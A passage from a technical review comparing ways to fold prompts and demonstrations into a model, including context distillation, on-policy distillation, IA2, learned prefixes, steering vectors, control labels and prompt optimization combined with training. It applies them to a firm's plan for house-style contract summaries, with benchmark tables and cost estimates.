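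Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, found a larger loss in performance. Their teacher, a model with 11 billion parameters, got a task description and four examples, while the student got only the input. On ten tasks, the teacher scored 43.4 for overlap with reference answers. Training raised the student's score from 9.0 to 34.7, which closed about three quarters of the gap, and the student used an eleventh as many tokens as the teacher.

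They also showed that a student can learn from more demonstrations than fit in one prompt. Each teacher prompt contains a different set, and the student trains on all the teachers' outputs. The firm could distil 40 full demonstrations this way, with five in each of eight prompts. The teacher can also reason step by step while the student learns only the final answer, so the firm would not have to pay for hidden reasoning. But a model may need some of that reasoning. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), distilling a prompt that asks for conciseness shortens a model's reasoning, and shortening it aggressively hurts performance on harder tasks.

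### Training on the student's own answers

In ordinary context distillation, the student trains on text written by the teacher, but in use it has to continue its own. If it starts a summary badly, nothing in its training has shown it how to recover. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore have the student write the answer without the prompt. The teacher reads the prompt, the input and the student's answer, and computes its own probabilities at every position. The loss at position $t$ is

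$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The two models have swapped places in the divergence, which changes what the student is penalised for. Suppose the teacher uses each of two good openings half the time, and the student uses one of them 99% of the time. The original divergence is 1.61, and the reversed one is 0.64. The reversed version mainly penalises the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't, and penalises it less for settling on one good answer. That may suit a firm that wants uniform summaries.

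Ye and colleagues distilled two system prompts, one for answering medical questions and one for recognising unsafe statements. Each row of the table compares the percentage accuracy of models of the same size on 500 test questions per task.

| Model and task | No prompt | Prompted | Context distillation | On-policy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
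| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Every student beat the prompted model it had learned from. This is surprising, because a student that copied its teacher perfectly would only equal it. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) calls the prompted model the method's theoretical upper limit, and in most of the experiments by Snell and colleagues the students did not exceed it. Ye and colleagues found similar results on mathematics and games, and suggest that those students benefited from seeing the training questions. In those experiments, they also kept the version of each student that scored best on the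 test itself. If they did the same in the system prompt experiments, this selection explains part of the students' advantage.

Training on the student's own answers also caused less forgetting. A 3-billion-parameter student learning the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter teacher scored about 4 points higher on the medical test when trained on its own answers than when trained on the teacher's. This fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training a model on its own outputs changes it less.

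Researchers haven't settled whether distillation works better on the teacher's answers or on text the student writes. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) reports that training on the teacher's answers is faster but levels off at lower performance. It also found that when the teacher has to continue the student's text, its predictions become much like the student's own, which leaves the student less to learn. For models that go through distillation repeatedly, *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) favours training on the teacher's answers, with failed ones filtered out.

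In all these versions, the student learns the teacher's flaws, so if the prompted model overlooks renewal dates, the student learns to overlook them too. One way to improve the teacher is to show it a good answer to the same task, as in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). The teacher there is the same model as the student, but it is given an expert's answer in its prompt and told to respond in its own words. For the firm, the teacher would see the contract and its approved summary, while the student would see only the contract. The student would then learn from how the model itself would write after reading the approved summary, which should change its weights less than learning to copy the editors' exact words.

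### Matching the activations first

Context distillation compares only what the two models write or predict. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, also compare what happens inside. They found that a model with demonstrations in its prompt and the same model fine-tuned on those demonstrations have quite different activations, especially in the middle layers. Their method adds a stage before SFT:

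1. Have the model answer a training question with the other training examples as demonstrations, and record the output of every attention layer at each token of the answer.
2. Give the model the same question and answer without the demonstrations, and train it until its attention outputs are close to the recorded ones.
3. Continue with ordinary SFT on the correct answers.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the base model Qwen3-4B with only four examples of each task. All the trained weights are in a LoRA adapter.

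| Task | Examples in the prompt | SFT | IA2, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 85.4 | 65.2 | 90.4 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 63.6 | 67.4 | 78.7 |
| True-or-false questions | 66.0 | 52.4 | 62.4 |
| School mathematics | 76.4 | 70.9 | 73.6 |
| Algebra | 60.4 | 50.4 | 55.3 |
| Science questions, written answers | 37.5 | 35.0 | 40.8 |

IA2 improved on plain SFT in every comparison, though results depended heavily on which four examples the model was given. On financial news, the standard deviation across sets of examples was about 14 points. With more examples, the model came closer to matching the performance of prompting. In algebra, it was 9.9 points behind with two examples and 2.7 points behind with eight.

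A small comparison with context distillation is more relevant to summaries because the answers were longer than one word. On school mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 28.2% after SFT on the prompted model's answers, 36.1% after context distillation, which trains on the prompted model's token probabilities, and 37.0% after training that matched both activations and answers. Context distillation therefore produced nearly all of the gain. IA2 also copies the prompted model's failures. In one case, the demonstrations made the prompted model worse, and the trained model got worse too.

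### Learned prompts

Training a soft prompt leaves the model's weights frozen and chooses the prompt's $m$ vectors $P$ with the usual SFT loss:

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \sum_i -\log p(y_i \mid P, x_i)$$

Prefix tuning does the same with the keys and values of every layer, so it has more numbers to adjust. Both stay the same size no matter how many examples they are trained on. In Llama 3.1-8B, a prefix of 32 positions takes about 4 megabytes, while the stored keys and values of the firm's five full demonstrations take 26.5 gigabytes. The limits that Petrov and colleagues proved still apply, so a prefix is better at bringing out a skill the model already has than at teaching it a new one.

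These methods need a training run for each new prompt. Gisting instead trains a model once to compress any prompt into a few special "gist tokens", so each new prompt needs only one pass through the model.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, train a prefix that starts from real demonstrations instead of random vectors. They compute the demonstrations' keys and values, as a prompt cache would, then adjust them by training. During training on each example, a mask hides that example's part of the prefix so that the model can't copy the answer. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Llama 3-8B scored 50.4% with ordinary demonstrations, 52.7% with a 32-position prefix, 51.7% with LoRA and 57.9% with Context Tuning. For Qwen3-32B, Context Tuning raised the score from 63.1% to 69.1%, while an ordinary prefix lowered it to 56.4%.

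The tuned prefix is as long as the demonstrations it came from, which is a drawback for long inputs. A prefix built from five full contracts would still take up 26.5 gigabytes. The firm could try building it from five approved summaries alone, which would take up about 0.3 gigabytes.

Lu and colleagues also combined their method with test-time training, which trains a LoRA adapter on each example with the others in the prompt. On 26 language tasks with GPT-2, an old model, adjusting only the weights gave 44.1%, adjusting only the prefix gave 44.2%, and adjusting both gave 47.6%. On the other benchmarks, the combination added between 0.4 and 2 points.

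### Steering the first token of the answer

Zhu and Zhu's prefix steering shifts the model's internal state around the last token of the prompt, leaving the prompt and the weights unchanged. A common way to find the vector for this shift is to average the model's activations over examples that show the desired behaviour and subtract the average over examples that don't. For these examples, the firm might use summaries in its house style and ordinary summaries of the same contracts.

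Zhu and Zhu proved that shifting one token can exactly match adding one prompt token. The match holds for a family of internal states, and outside that family the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. Each additional prompt token can make the family smaller, which suggests that one shift could replace a short instruction more easily than a long set of rules.

Zhu and Zhu found that steering briefly often preserved more of the model's general ability than steering every token, with about the same control over its behaviour. This trade-off between ability and control was competitive with prompting and sometimes better. Early steering could also still influence the format of the final answer after a stretch of reasoning.

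### Control labels

A prompt can also select among behaviours the model learned in training. In training with control labels, a program or an LLM judge labels each training output with attributes such as length and formality. The labels go into the prompt, and SFT teaches the model to produce outputs that match them. After training, the user sets the labels for each request. SteerLM is a well-known example. Spectrum Tuning has a similar aim but uses examples in the prompt instead of labels.

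Labels would let the firm train on drafts it now throws away, because a good 400-word summary is a correct example of "length: 400". They would also let an editor include which country's law governs the contract for the one client who wants to know. If half the training summaries mention the governing law and are labeled as doing so, the editor can use that label to request the sentence.

The model has to learn to respond to the label rather than to other features that happen to accompany it. Snell and colleagues tested this by training a student to associate four tasks with numbers, then reassigning the numbers and training again. When each number always appeared with the same kind of text, the student scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, so it was relying mostly on the text. When they mixed the texts, it scored 70% with the right number and 16% with a wrong one. The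 firm should therefore use every label with every type of contract. If only leases had the governing-law label, the model might mention the governing law in every lease and in no other type of contract.

### Improving the prompt and the weights together

Automatic prompt optimization searches for a better prompt, whereas the methods so far leave the prompt unchanged. A program proposes versions, runs each on training examples, scores the results and keeps the best. *GEPA* (2025) has a language model reflect on its attempts and rewrite the instructions. Across six tasks, this brought gains of 12% to 13% over the starting prompts, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, an earlier optimizer that also selects demonstrations. GEPA's prompts are often detailed instructions, so the firm's editors could read and correct them.

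Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, compared prompt optimization, weight training and the two combined on three tasks: sorting bank customers' queries, finding evidence for claims, and answering requests without leaking private details. They used two models with about 8 billion parameters. To combine the methods, they first optimized the prompts with MIPROv2, then trained the weights by reinforcement learning with those prompts fixed.

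| Method | Average score | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.3 | – |
| Optimized prompts | 70.0 | 1.4 |
| Trained weights | 71.2 | 37 |
| Both | 73.4 | about 39 |

Combining prompt optimization with weight training did best in four of the six pairings of model and task, tied with weight training alone in one, and did worse than it in the other. Ziems and colleagues think a good prompt helps because reinforcement learning can only reward good answers if the model sometimes produces them. Prompt optimization alone brought more than half of the total gain in about 1/27 of the computing time that weight training took, so it makes sense to try it first.

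In other studies, combining prompting and training also works better than using either alone, but how much each contributes depends on the task. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), a model checking difficult claims succeeded 21.2% of the time with both, 11.6% with trained weights alone and 10.6% with improved prompts alone. On mathematics, almost all of the gain came from the weights. When the improved prompts were distilled into the weights, performance levelled off below that of the combination, which is a reason to keep a prompt that works even after training.

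In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) alternated weight training with a search over the prompts and the code that manages a model's tools. On question answering, mathematics and chess puzzles, the combination beat the better of the two methods used alone by at least 7.7 points. In mathematics, the search achieved almost nothing until a little weight training had enabled the model to use its results. Alternating in small steps also beat finishing all the weight training first, by 5 points on question answering and 9 on mathematics.

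The prompt used during training also matters. Bo, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* that SFT with a poor training prompt could do worse than prompt optimization without training. Their remedy is a network that generates a prompt and a LoRA adapter for each input. On all four of their question sets, it beat the methods that used only prompts or only training.

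Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check. *Tuning Less, Prompting More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers translation and rewriting text in another style, which are closer to house style. Training small models with retrieved examples in the prompt beat both SFT and DPO.

### A combination for the contracts

The firm's main difficulty with distillation is that its teacher would also have to read a 40,000-token contract, and the student would inherit whatever the teacher missed. Du and colleagues' recitation method could give it a better teacher. The firm might proceed as follows:

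1. Optimize the rules on a few dozen contracts, with editors approving the final wording.
2. For 250 other contracts, have the model copy out the relevant clauses, then write the summary in a fresh prompt from those clauses, the rules and five approved summaries.
3. Have a program discard summaries that are over 300 words or have no date in the first sentence. Editors check a sample of the rest against the contracts.
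4. Train a LoRA adapter on about 200 of the remaining summaries, with the whole contract as the input and a few control labels after it.

At Gemini 3.5 Flash's prices, the teacher costs about 10 cents per contract, or $25 in all, if the copied clauses run to 3,000 tokens. Training adds $243, for a total of $268, compared with $17,700 for editors to write the summaries. Using the adapter instead of the two-step prompt would save almost 4 cents per summary, so the firm would recover the $268 after about 7,300 contracts, not counting the editors' checks. Each time the firm changed a rule, it would spend another $268, plus the cost of new tests.

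The program in step 3 lets the student improve on its teacher, but only on rules a program can check. If the teacher omits an important deadline in 5% of contracts, about ten of the 200 summaries would train the student to do the same. The student also has to find the clauses and write the summary in one pass, which may be harder than doing this in two steps, as the teacher does.

How much control the firm keeps depends on the method:

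| Method | What the firm can still edit | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Context distillation or IA2 | The teacher's prompt, followed by new training | Detach the adapter |
| Soft prompt, prefix or Context Tuning | The training examples, followed by new training | Leave it out of the prompt |
| Prefix steering | The strength of the steering, for each request | Set the strength to zero |
| Control labels | The labelled attributes, for each request | Detach the adapter |
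| Optimized prompt with trained weights | The wording, though the weights have adapted to the old one | Detach the adapter and keep the prompt |

The firm would need an open-weight model for prefix steering, learned prefixes and IA2, since these require access to the model's internal states. A provider's SFT service is enough for the plan above.

Nobody seems to have tested this plan, and most of the evidence for it comes from short inputs. Ye and colleagues distilled prompts of up to 16,384 tokens, but the problems that followed them were short. Ziems and colleagues excluded training examples with any single model call over 8,192 tokens. The best evidence on long inputs is the PrefEval training by Zhao, Hong and colleagues, tested at up to 23,000 tokens, and OPSDL, tested at 128,000. Both train a model to match its own behaviour under easier conditions, as distillation does. The contracts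 fall between these two lengths, but neither experiment asked for a summary in a particular style.
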